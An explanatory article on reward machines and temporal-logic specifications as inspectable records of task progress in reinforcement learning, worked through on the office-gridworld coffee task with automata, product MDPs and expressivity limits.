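# Reward machines and temporal-logic specifications as inspectable records of task progress in reinforcement learning

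## Why give a learning agent an explicit record of task progress?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trying actions in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Many tasks come in stages, and a later stage counts only if the earlier ones have taken place. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that tracks which stage the agent has reached and gives rewards accordingly. A temporal-logic specification describes the same kind of task as a formula about the order of events, which software can convert into a similar machine. Either way, the machine's current state records how far the task has progressed. This record is separate from what the agent has learned, and people and other programs can inspect it.

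### Rewards, and what they leave out

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ, normally a little below 1. A policy π(a | s) is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the return from time t is

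G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is four steps away counts for about 0.66 now, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Most learning algorithms rely on this. Q-learning, a standard one, keeps one estimate of future return for each state-action pair and corrects it using the estimates for the next state. This makes sense only if the state captures everything in the past that affects future rewards.

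A learning agent normally sees only the outputs of its reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, thought this odd. There are good reasons why an agent might not know the transition probabilities of its world, but a programmer has already written the reward function in code, often with clear stages in mind. When the agent queries that code, it gets back a number and can't see the stages.

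An evaluator, meaning anyone who has to judge a specification, a run or a trained policy, often can't tell how far the task has progressed either. A reward log of 0, 0, 0, 0 could come from an agent one step from success, one wandering about, or one that ruined the task at the start. Reading the reward code helps if it is short and clear, though *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes reward design as tedious and error-prone even for the people doing it.

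A reward function is harder to inspect when it is itself a neural network. Developers of language models train reward models, which are networks that score a response with a single number. The usual tools for looking inside language models do not fit reward models, because those tools end in a projection onto the model's vocabulary and a reward model has no vocabulary output. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library that rebuilds these tools for reward models. In robotics, developers also train networks to estimate how far along a task is. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of that work, points out that a reward may improve a policy without faithfully representing progress, so good behaviour after training is weak evidence that the reward tracked the task.

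### The coffee task

The standard example in this field is the office gridworld, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018. The agent moves through a small office building one cell up, down, left or right at a time. It picks up coffee by reaching a coffee machine and mail by reaching the mail room, and it delivers either by reaching the office. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. Patrol tasks use four other cells, labeled A to D. In the coffee task, the agent must fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking a decoration. It earns a reward of 1 for the delivery and 0 for everything else.

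*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through a run on a 12-by-9 grid. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to a coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and then moves down twice to the office at (4, 4). The last move earns a reward of 1.

Suppose instead that the agent goes straight down twice from its starting cell without getting the coffee. Its last move is the same as before, down from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but this time the reward is 0. No function of position and action alone can return both rewards for the same move, so the reward is non-Markovian, meaning it depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present state and action.

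The state in this example should have included whether the agent is carrying coffee. Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what counts as the state, and all the methods that follow add something to the state. They differ in what they add and in who can read the addition.

The difficulty also arises outside toy offices. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) illustrates it with a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it, perhaps within the last k steps. The paper lists other common cases, including deadlines, responses to commands, and safety constraints that must hold throughout. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) cites a stronger result, a 2021 proof by Abel and colleagues that for some tasks no Markovian reward function captures the behaviour people want.

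### Propositions, labels and traces

A few named events are enough to describe what happened earlier, without listing every cell the agent crossed. A proposition is such an event or condition, true or false at each step. The coffee task needs three: *coffee* (the agent is at a coffee machine), *office* (it is at the office) and *decoration* (it has stepped on a decoration). The labelling function detects them by taking the old state, action and new state of a single step and returning the set of propositions that are true there. On most cells of the grid, that set is empty.

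The sequence of these sets over a run is the trace. The successful run above has the trace

⟨ {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} ⟩

and a run in which the agent fetches coffee and then walks into a decoration might have the trace

⟨ {}, {coffee}, {}, {decoration} ⟩.

Parac and colleagues call the first a goal trace and the second a dead-end trace, since nothing the agent does afterwards can complete the task. The direct walk to the office gives ⟨ {}, {}, {office} ⟩, an incomplete trace, because the agent has not finished the task but can still turn round and get the coffee.

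A trace is appealing because it omits nearly everything about a run, but Parac and colleagues state that the labels must keep enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the task. If the programmer leaves out the label *decoration*, a run in which the agent smashes a decoration on the way to the office has the same trace as a clean delivery, and no machine that reads traces can distinguish the two. A detector can also miss an event or report one that never occurred, which needs to be handled separately.

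### Three ways to carry the past

A policy could in principle take the whole history as its input, but the number of possible histories soon grows so large that the history has to be compressed. The office grid has only 108 cells, but there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten actions.

The most direct method is to put past events into the state. A programmer can do this by hand, adding a variable for each event the agent must remember, but Bacchus and colleagues found that choosing good variables generally takes "considerable cleverness", especially when the enlarged state space has to stay small. The common shortcut is to feed the agent its last few observations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues demonstrate the limits of this shortcut with a maze in which a coloured cue at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. The window of past observations has to grow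 with the corridor, although only two observations matter. In a variant where the agent must first find the cue, no fixed window is long enough, because an agent that has not yet learned the task can take any number of steps. The coffee task has the same problem, since an untrained agent can wander indefinitely between the coffee machine and the office.

A recurrent neural network does not need the window. It carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from step to step and learns from experience what to store there. This is an advantage when nobody can name the relevant events beforehand. But such networks need a lot of data and are difficult to tune, according to *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023).

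The remaining option is to declare a finite set of progress states. Four are enough for the coffee task: no coffee yet, has coffee, delivered, and decoration broken. Pairing them with the 108 cells gives at most 432 combinations. The reward is Markovian again on these pairs, so ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an automaton used this way as an external memory, where each state indicates which subgoals the agent has achieved.

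This option requires more work from people at the outset. According to *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward machines are most natural where the relevant stages are specified, symbolic, or can be inferred as an automaton. They seem to help in those cases. *Learning Symbolic Representations* and Parac and colleagues each found that agents using automata did better than agents trained with a recurrent version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, even though the automata were learned from data. However, small automata could represent the test tasks, so the results don't show whether this approach would help on tasks whose stages nobody can name.

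### What "inspectable" means

A declared progress state can help the learner perform better, but it matters to an evaluator because it is inspectable. The term has a fairly narrow sense here: what the state stands for is fixed in advance, and a person or program can read the state at any step and recompute it afterwards from the log. Here is the successful coffee run again, with the progress state beside it.

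| Step | Cell | True propositions | Reward on arrival | Progress state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | none | – | no coffee yet |
| 1 | (3, 6) | coffee | 0 | has coffee |
| 2 | (4, 6) | none | 0 | has coffee |
| 3 | (4, 5) | none | 0 | has coffee |
| 4 | (4, 4) | office | 1 | delivered |

The agent stands on cell (4, 6) twice. Only the last column distinguishes the two visits and shows that the agent has accomplished something. The cell and the labels are the same both times, and the rewards up to step 3 don't reflect any progress.

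That column is also easy to check. In Parac and colleagues' definition, each new machine state follows from the previous one and the current label, so a trace determines exactly one sequence of machine states. An auditor with the trace and the machine can rebuild the column without access to the agent. If the result differs from what the system logged during the run, the software or the log is faulty.

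A recurrent network's hidden state passes part of this test, because anyone with the weights and the inputs can recompute the vector and print it. But no one decided beforehand what the numbers stand for, and finding out takes research that may not succeed. The declared state has a meaning from the start because somebody wrote it down.

The sense is narrow because it covers only the record of the task. The policy that reads the record may still be a large neural network, so an evaluator can see that the agent has its coffee and is two cells from the office without knowing why it has just turned left.

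### Where the two encodings came from

Temporal logic entered computer science as a way to prove programs correct. Up to the 1970s, most work on program correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute something and stop, whereas an operating system is supposed to keep running. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) argued that correctness for both kinds of program comes down to invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout execution, and eventuality, meaning that whenever one situation arises another will follow. His example of eventuality was an operating system that eventually grants every request. He adapted his formal system from a tense logic that the philosophers Rescher and Urquhart had studied. In the coffee task, "break no decoration" is an invariance and "deliver the coffee" is an eventuality.

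Bacchus and colleagues applied this kind of logic to rewards. Because there are infinitely many possible histories, they attached rewards to formulas rather than to individual histories. They chose a logic that looks backwards in time, reasoning that an agent should earn its reward for what has actually happened. Their algorithm produced an ordinary MDP by tagging each environment state with a formula that summarizes the relevant past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a software platform for comparing several methods of this type. These methods were all for planning, where the transition probabilities are known. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) moved closer to learning. It uses a variant of linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of "always", "eventually" and "until". The variant's operators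 have a fixed probability of expiring at each step so that a learner can approximate them in finite time.

Reward machines came out of reinforcement learning a year later, for a different reason. Toro Icarte and colleagues wanted agents to learn from fewer steps of experience, so they exposed the structure of the reward for the learner to exploit. Their argument did not involve evaluators. The same group was also working with logic at the time, and *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) used LTL formulas to specify many tasks for one agent. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) connected the two approaches by showing how to translate LTL and several other formal languages into reward machines automatically. It proposed reward machines as a common form for reward functions, whatever language people write them in.

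## How does a reward machine track a task?

A reward machine begins in a fixed state and reads one label per step, where a label is the set of propositions true at that step. On each label it moves to a next state, possibly the same one, and determines a reward. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a tuple

R = ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩

Here U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the state in which every run begins. F is a set of terminal states, disjoint from U, and the task ends when the machine enters one. F may be empty for tasks that never end. The transition function δᵤ takes the current machine state and label and returns the next machine state. The reward function δᵣ determines the agent's reward.

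This tuple does not distinguish success from failure. Delivering the coffee and smashing a decoration both end the task, so both could lead to the same terminal state, and an evaluator would have to check the last reward to tell which had happened. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) uses accepting states for completed tasks and rejecting states for tasks the agent can no longer complete. This convention is better for inspection, so the examples below follow it.

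The function δᵣ comes in two forms. In a simple reward machine, it takes the machine state and the label and returns a number. In a general one, it takes only the machine state and returns a reward function, which computes the number from the old environment state, the action and the new environment state. A general machine could, for example, penalize the agent for moving fast while it carries coffee, even if no proposition describes speed. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every simple machine is a special case of a general one, since a programmer can build the labelling function into the reward functions. An auditor can recompute every reward from the trace and a simple machine, but with a general machine also needs a log of the environment states and actions.

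### The coffee machine, step by step

The machine for the coffee task has two working states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (has coffee), an accepting state (delivered) and a rejecting state (decoration broken). From u₀, a label with *coffee* but not *decoration* leads to u₁. From u₁, a label with *office* but not *decoration* leads to the accepting state and gives a reward of 1. From either working state, any label with *decoration* leads to the rejecting state. All other labels leave the machine in its current state, and every transition except the delivery gives a reward of 0.

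The "but not *decoration*" conditions keep the machine deterministic. Without them, a label containing both *office* and *decoration* would match two transitions out of u₁, and the trace would no longer determine the machine state.

Suppose the agent first walks to the office empty-handed, then goes back for coffee and returns.

| Move | New cell | Label | Machine state after the move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
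| start | (4, 6) | – | u₀ | – |
| 1 | (4, 5) | {} | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | {office} | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | {} | u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 6) | {} | u₀ | 0 |
| 5 | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | (4, 6) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| 7 | (4, 5) | {} | u₁ | 0 |
| 8 | (4, 4) | {office} | delivered | 1 |

Moves 2 and 8 differ only in the machine's state before the move, which is why they earn different rewards. If the agent had hit a decoration on move 7, the machine would have entered its rejecting state and the run would have ended with no reward.

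### Coffee and mail in either order

A task can also require the agent to deliver both coffee and mail, collected in either order. Leaving decorations out, the machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues draw for this task has four working states: u₀ for nothing collected, u₁ for coffee only, u₂ for mail only and u₃ for both. *Coffee* leads from u₀ to u₁ and from u₂ to u₃. *Mail* leads from u₀ to u₂ and from u₁ to u₃. From u₃, *office* ends the task and gives a reward of 1.

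An agent that gets coffee and then mail passes through states u₀, u₁ and u₃, while one that gets the mail first passes through u₀, u₂ and u₃. An agent that visits the coffee machine five times and crosses the building twice before it finds the mail room also reaches u₃. The machine merges these histories because the reward from then on doesn't depend on which one occurred.

It doesn't matter in this office how the machine responds in u₀ when *coffee* and *mail* are both true, because no cell has both. According to *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), different machines can encode the same reward function, provided they agree on the label sequences that the environment can produce. Two machines that differ only in how they handle *coffee* and *mail* together would therefore reward every possible run identically, but they could give different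 rewards if the office were later changed so that one cell had both.

### The product MDP

The product MDP is the formal version of pairing cells with progress states. Each of its states is a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. Its actions and discount factor are those of the original environment, and its transition probabilities are

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

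where L is the labelling function. Once the machine is in a terminal state it stays there and pays nothing more. For the office with the coffee-and-mail machine, this gives at most 108 × 5 = 540 pairs.

In the product, moves 2 and 8 of the coffee run start from different states, ⟨(4, 5), u₀⟩ and ⟨(4, 5), u₁⟩, so an ordinary reward function can assign 0 to one and 1 to the other. The current pair and the action determine the reward and the probability of each next pair, so earlier moves have no further influence.

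A policy for the product, π(a | s, u), chooses actions based on the environment state s and the machine state u. It earns the same expected return there as in the original environment with the machine running alongside, because the machine adds no randomness. Each run through the office produces exactly one sequence of machine states, so it corresponds to exactly one run through the product, with the same probability and the same reward at every step. An optimal policy for the product is therefore optimal for the original task. The conversion's only drawback is a larger state space.

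*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) notes that, for discounted rewards, optimal policies on the product of the environment and the machine need no memory of their own. The machine state holds everything such a policy has to remember about the past, and an evaluator can read that state too.

### What a reader can infer from a machine state

If two runs of a simple machine reach the same machine state, the same subsequent labels will produce the same rewards, since δᵤ and δᵣ have no other inputs. A person can therefore follow the transitions out of a machine state to work out which sequences of labels will earn a reward from there. From u₃, the agent only needs to visit the office, while from u₁ it must reach the mail room first.

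Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, work with a coarser summary of the same kind. Their monitor gives one of four verdicts on the trace so far:

- *true* if the trace satisfies the specification and every continuation will too;
- *currently true* if it satisfies the specification but some continuation would not;
- *currently false* if it does not yet satisfy the specification but some continuation would;
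- *false* if no continuation can.

In the coffee task, u₀ and u₁ both have the verdict *currently false*, so the verdict alone does not show whether the agent has its coffee. An earlier system, RMLGym, hid the monitor's state, which made the rewards non-Markovian from the agent's point of view. Donnelly and colleagues therefore give the agent the monitor's full state.

The machine state leaves out much else about a run. For example, u₃ alone doesn't show whether the coffee or the mail came first, or how long the agent took. The logged sequence of machine states shows the order. An evaluator who wants the current state to record it too can split u₃ in two, though this adds a distinction that doesn't affect the reward.

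The machine's state also doesn't show how many steps remain. An agent in u₁ of the coffee machine may be one cell from the office or on the far side of the building. Counting the remaining transitions doesn't help much, because a single transition can take two moves or two hundred.

The machine state also doesn't give the probability of success, which depends on the policy and the environment. Suppose a door locks behind the agent while it is still looking for coffee, and the agent can no longer complete the task. If no proposition records that the door has locked, the machine stays in u₀, just as it would if the agent were about to succeed. A rejecting state is evidence of failure, but a working state such as u₀ is evidence only that no failure covered by the labels has occurred.

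### What a finite machine can and cannot reward

Toro Icarte and colleagues list three facts about what reward machines can express. A machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward, because such a reward doesn't depend on history and the machine can output the same ordinary reward function at every step. History can affect the reward only through a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, and a machine cannot count without limit. An example of a regular expression is "Any number of steps without coffee or a broken decoration, then coffee, then any number of steps without the office or a broken decoration, then the office".

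The last fact holds because the machine has finitely many states. If a machine with n states reads *mail* n times in a row, it passes through n + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state must repeat. Two different amounts of mail have then led to the same state, and the machine must give both the same rewards for the same later events. A machine can count up to a fixed limit, but this takes extra states. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives a reward machine for visiting a petrol station exactly once.

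*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL for a different reason, which is that they cannot express conditions on infinite sequences, such as "visit the mail room again and again, forever." A machine with no terminal states can reward each visit, but at no point in the run has the agent conclusively met or broken the condition.

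Ordinary reward machines also handle timing and noisy rewards poorly. They can count steps towards a short deadline by using a state for each step, but they have no clock. *About Time* (2025) adds timing constraints, so that a specification can penalize delays and reward prompt actions. A simple machine outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the definition to cover them.

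### More expressive machines, and what they cost a reader

Other extensions let reward machines track patterns that aren't regular, or make large machines shorter to write. Each moves part of the record out of the machine state and into something else that a reader has to follow.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that transitions can raise or lower, and lets the next transition depend on whether each counter is at zero. The paper tests this on a harder office task, in which the agent collects all the mail, a random amount in each episode, then makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and delivers everything. The automaton for this task has two counters and three working states: collect mail, make coffee, deliver. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of stage and counter values, so it grows with the largest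 possible amount of mail. Bester and colleagues had to write complex algorithms to generate those machines, and found the results hard to specify and verify.

The short diagram makes it easier to check whether the specification means what it should. But the complexity remains in the counter values, which join the product MDP, and a reader learns little from a log entry such as "making coffee" without them. Two counters are also enough to simulate any computer program, so no general method can decide whether a given automaton could ever reach its accepting state. For a finite machine, a simple graph search is enough to decide this. Bester and colleagues limit the length of episodes, which keeps the counters finite.

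*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, which is a list where the machine can read and change only the top entry. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and then retrace its path back. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way out, it removes the top entry whenever the agent makes the opposite of that move. A machine with one stack can track strictly more tasks than a machine with one counter, and strictly fewer than a machine with two counters.

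With four directions and up to ten moves, the stack can have about 1.4 million different contents, and without a limit on the number of moves the product MDP is infinite. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that see only the top k entries. In the maze, k = 1 is enough for the agent because the top entry determines the next move back, but an auditor needs the whole stack to predict the rest of the route.

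The Runtime Monitoring Language that Donnelly and colleagues use can store values from earlier events. For example, a specification can require an agent that has moved north some distance to move south the same distance next. The machine state is the part of the specification still to be fulfilled, with the stored values filled in. Each state is quite readable, but there may be infinitely many, in which case nobody can draw the full machine and check it.

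Furelos-Blanco and colleagues let one reward machine call another as a subroutine. In a grid world based on crafting, the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather, in either order. They do not allow recursion, so every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine and hierarchies cannot express any additional tasks. The flat machine can have exponentially more states and edges. The hierarchy gives readers small parts with recognisable names, but they have to keep track of which machine is active and where control returns when it finishes.

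*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels the edges of a reward machine with first-order formulas, whose quantifiers let a specification refer to "all" or "any" objects of a kind. One of its tasks is to visit all yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, then the goal. An ordinary reward machine needs states to record which yellow checkpoints have been visited, and ten checkpoints have 1,024 possible subsets. FORM uses one edge for "all yellow", however many there are.

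Of these extensions, FORM departs furthest from using the machine state as the record of task progress. To tell when the agent has visited every yellow checkpoint, it keeps a buffer of all observations since the machine entered its current state. An agent that has visited nine of ten yellow checkpoints is therefore in the same machine state as one that has visited none. This means the environment state and machine state together are no longer enough to make the reward Markovian, and an auditor who logs only machine states will miss most of the progress.

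### Objectives beyond any scalar reward

All these machines produce one number per step, and the agent still maximises the expected discounted sum of these numbers. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked which objectives this setup cannot express when the reward is Markovian. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, arguing that identifying the best policy is not enough because training in a complex environment rarely finds it. They proved limits for three kinds of objective.

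A single reward can trade off several rewards only through a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes "maximise whichever expected return is lowest" and "maximise the second return provided the first reaches a threshold". The second limit concerns risk aversion, which economists model with a utility function that flattens out as the payoff grows, so that a certain payoff of 5 can be preferable to a 50% chance of 11. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward can reproduce such a function of another reward's return across all possible runs. The third limit concerns tasks that Skalse and Abate call modal, which depend on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some reward ranks the policies correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the modal part of the task has no effect.

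Skalse and Abate mention reward machines as a way to extend Markovian rewards but don't work out which limits they remove. Part of the answer follows from their explanation of the first two limits. The best choice may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, and a Markovian reward can't take that into account. A reward machine can record the total in its state if there are only a few possible totals. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for the first coffee delivered, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. Ignoring discounting, a policy that always delivers one coffee earns 1, while a policy with an even chance of delivering three or none earns 0.875 on average. At a flat rate of 1 per coffee, the second policy would earn more, averaging 1.5 against 1. Finite memory can therefore express some risk aversion, but not in general, because a discounted return depends on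 the timing of every reward and a finite machine can't store that for runs of any length.

Memory does not help when the objective applies to averages over many runs. Suppose the agent can serve either the coffee drinkers or the people waiting for mail, and the aim is to maximise the lower of their two expected returns. Always serving one group leaves the other with 0, while tossing a coin gives each group 0.5, so the coin toss is the best of these three policies. But under any reward machine, the coin toss's expected return is the average of the other two policies' returns, so it can't exceed both. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly prove that no way of scoring individual runs can express "reach this outcome with at least a given probability, and be indifferent beyond that". A reward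 machine scores individual runs, so this limit applies to it however many states it has.

The modal limit also applies to reward machines. A machine reads only what has happened, while whether the agent could still return to the start depends on the transition probabilities. A programmer could add a proposition for this, but its detector would need a model of the environment. Skalse and Abate point out that LTL has the same limit, since its formulas also describe only what occurs.

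Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying objectives and found that reward machines and LTL can each express rankings that the other cannot. Their comparison covers policies that depend only on the current environment state, and they expect many, but not all, of the results to hold for policies with memory. Under a reward machine, a tiny change in a policy can change its value only slightly, but under LTL it can change the value sharply. For example, an agent with any fixed chance of breaking a decoration at each step will almost surely break one in an infinite run, so the probability of satisfying "never break a decoration" drops from 1 to 0 as soon as that chance is above zero. LTL is also limited because a formula is either true or false of a run. Given three policies that each produce a single fixed run, LTL must rank at least two of them equal, while a reward machine can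 give them values of 1, 2 and 3.

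## How does a temporal-logic formula become a progress tracker?

A person writing a reward machine has to choose its states and transitions. With temporal logic, the person writes a formula about the whole trace, and a program derives the states from it. The formula needs only four temporal operators besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

### The operators

Number the positions of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on. A proposition is true at a position if it belongs to the label there. For any formulas φ and ψ:

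- X φ ("next") is true at position i if position i + 1 exists and φ is true there.
- F φ ("eventually") is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at some position j, which may be i itself or a later one, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

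A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

The operator "until" is stricter than the English word because "φ until ψ" requires ψ to happen. An agent that wanders forever without breaking anything or reaching the office does not satisfy "no broken decoration until the office". A variant called weak until drops this requirement. "Until" is also looser than the English word because φ can stay true after ψ happens, and φ need never be true if ψ is true at the start. The order of the two arguments is easy to confuse. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define "until" correctly in symbols but swap its arguments when they explain it in words.

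### When the trace ends

LTL describes infinite traces, which suited the operating systems Pnueli was concerned with. LTLf uses the same operators to describe finite traces, which suits tasks that end. De Giacomo and Vardi show that moving to finite traces changes the meaning of some familiar formulas.

Let m mean that the agent is in the mail room. On an infinite trace, G F m requires the agent to visit the mail room again and again. On a finite trace, F m must also be true at the last position, where "eventually" can only mean "now", so the formula requires only that the agent end its run in the mail room. F G m means "at some point, stay in the mail room for good" on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it is equivalent to G F m. G(c → F o), "whenever the agent gets coffee, it reaches the office then or later", keeps its intended meaning on finite traces.

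"Next" also behaves differently at the last position. X φ is false there for any φ, because there is no next position. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) points out that "not next φ" and "next not φ" are therefore no longer equivalent. For example, the rule G(o → X ¬o) requires the agent to leave the office one step after each arrival, so every run that ends with a delivery breaks it. The usual remedy is the weak next operator, N φ, which is true at the last position and equivalent to X φ everywhere else. G(o → N ¬o) allows the agent to finish in the office.

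### Compiling the coffee task by hand

With c for coffee, o for office and d for a broken decoration, the coffee task is

(¬d) U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X((¬d) U (o ∧ ¬d)))

In words, the agent breaks no decoration until it gets coffee, and from the next step on, it breaks none until it reaches the office. The formula repeats ¬d beside c and o because "until" places no condition on φ at the step where ψ comes true. The X requires the office visit to come after the coffee. Without it, a single label containing both c and o would complete the task. On the trace of the successful run, ⟨ {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o} ⟩, the outer "until" ends at position 1, and the inner one starts at position 2 and ends at position 4.

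A procedure called progression can turn this formula into an automaton. Progression reads one label and rewrites the formula into a condition on the rest of the trace. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) developed it in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* so that a planning program could abandon a partial plan once no continuation could satisfy the formula.

| Formula | What remains after reading one label |
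|---|---|
| a proposition p | true if p is in the label, otherwise false |
| ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | the same connective, applied to what remains of each part |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | (what remains of φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | (what remains of φ) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | (what remains of ψ) ∨ ((what remains of φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

Bacchus and Kabanza proved that, on an infinite trace, a formula is true at position i exactly when the rewritten formula is true at position i + 1.

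Call the whole coffee formula W and its inner part H, so that H = (¬d) U (o ∧ ¬d) and W = (¬d) U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X H). Progression from W gives three results:

- If the label contains neither c nor d, the first part of the "until" rule is false and the second leaves W, so W remains.
- If the label contains c but not d, the first part leaves H and the second leaves W, so H ∨ W remains.
- If the label contains d, both parts are false, so false remains.

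H ∨ W is equivalent to H. Any trace that satisfies W has an office visit with no decoration broken up to that point, and H requires nothing more. Progression from H leaves true on a label with o but not d, false on any label with d, and H on all others. True and false never change again. The result is an automaton with four states:

| State | Remaining formula | Label with d | c only | o only | c and o | None |
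|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for coffee | W | rejected | has coffee | waiting | has coffee | waiting |
| Has coffee | H | rejected | has coffee | accepted | accepted | has coffee |
| Accepted | true | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Rejected | false | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

These are the states and transitions of the coffee reward machine. "Waiting for coffee" is u₀, "has coffee" is u₁, and the other two are its terminal states. The formula doesn't set any rewards, so the programmer still has to add them.

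Bacchus and Kabanza's program would not have made the step from H ∨ W to H, because it simplifies only expressions that contain true or false. Its record would be H ∨ W after the first coffee and H ∨ (H ∨ W) after a second visit to the coffee machine. The second formula is correct but harder to read. A program can remove the duplicates with little computation, but recognising in general that two different formulas mean the same thing is computationally hard.

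On a finite trace, the automaton must also classify runs that end before the formula has reduced to true or false. An unfinished "until" counts as failure, so a run that ends in "has coffee" does not satisfy the task. The rule G ¬d stays the same after every harmless step, and a run that ends there has kept the rule. An automaton for G ¬d therefore starts in an accepting state and leaves it only if a decoration breaks. In a progress log, "accepted" can mean that the task is complete or only that the agent has not yet broken the rule, so readers should check which is meant.

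### How large the automaton can get

A formula that takes up a whole line produced only four states here, but other formulas can produce vastly more. De Giacomo and Vardi start with an automaton that has one state for each subformula. It is about as large as the formula, but it can require several states to accept the rest of the trace at once. Treating each set of subformulas as a single state gives an ordinary nondeterministic automaton with up to 2ⁿ states for n subformulas. The same trace can still lead to several different states, so this automaton does not yet provide a single record of progress. A deterministic automaton does, but it must track every set that is still possible, which can take up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 5, the two limits are 32 and about 4.3 billion. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) gives the same growth rates, singly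 exponential for nondeterministic automata and doubly exponential for deterministic ones.

Pure-past formulas describe what has happened so far, such as "the agent is at the office, it got coffee earlier, and it has never broken a decoration". *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) notes that they can express exactly the same tasks as LTLf, but their deterministic automata are only singly exponential in the size of the formula. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) explains that the automaton only has to track which subformulas hold on the trace so far. The backward-looking logic that Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove chose for rewards therefore has a computational advantage too.

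Typical tasks stay far below the limits. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, measured automata for several families of tasks. In a simulated robot environment with coloured zones, a set of small benchmark tasks from earlier work needed 9 states on average. A harder family, which offered the agent eight alternative sequences of four goals each and one thing to avoid throughout, needed 1,162 states. Their software builds a state only when a run reaches it, and it built about seven per run on the harder family. This makes large formulas usable during a run, but an evaluator examining every possible path still has to build the whole automaton.

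Every LTLf formula can be translated into an equivalent finite automaton, but the reverse is not always possible. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a condition that must come true after an even number of steps, which LTLf cannot express. A reward machine can check this by alternating between two working states. De Giacomo and Vardi propose a richer logic, LDLf, which allows regular expressions inside the temporal operators and can express everything a finite automaton can.

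### Three records of the same run

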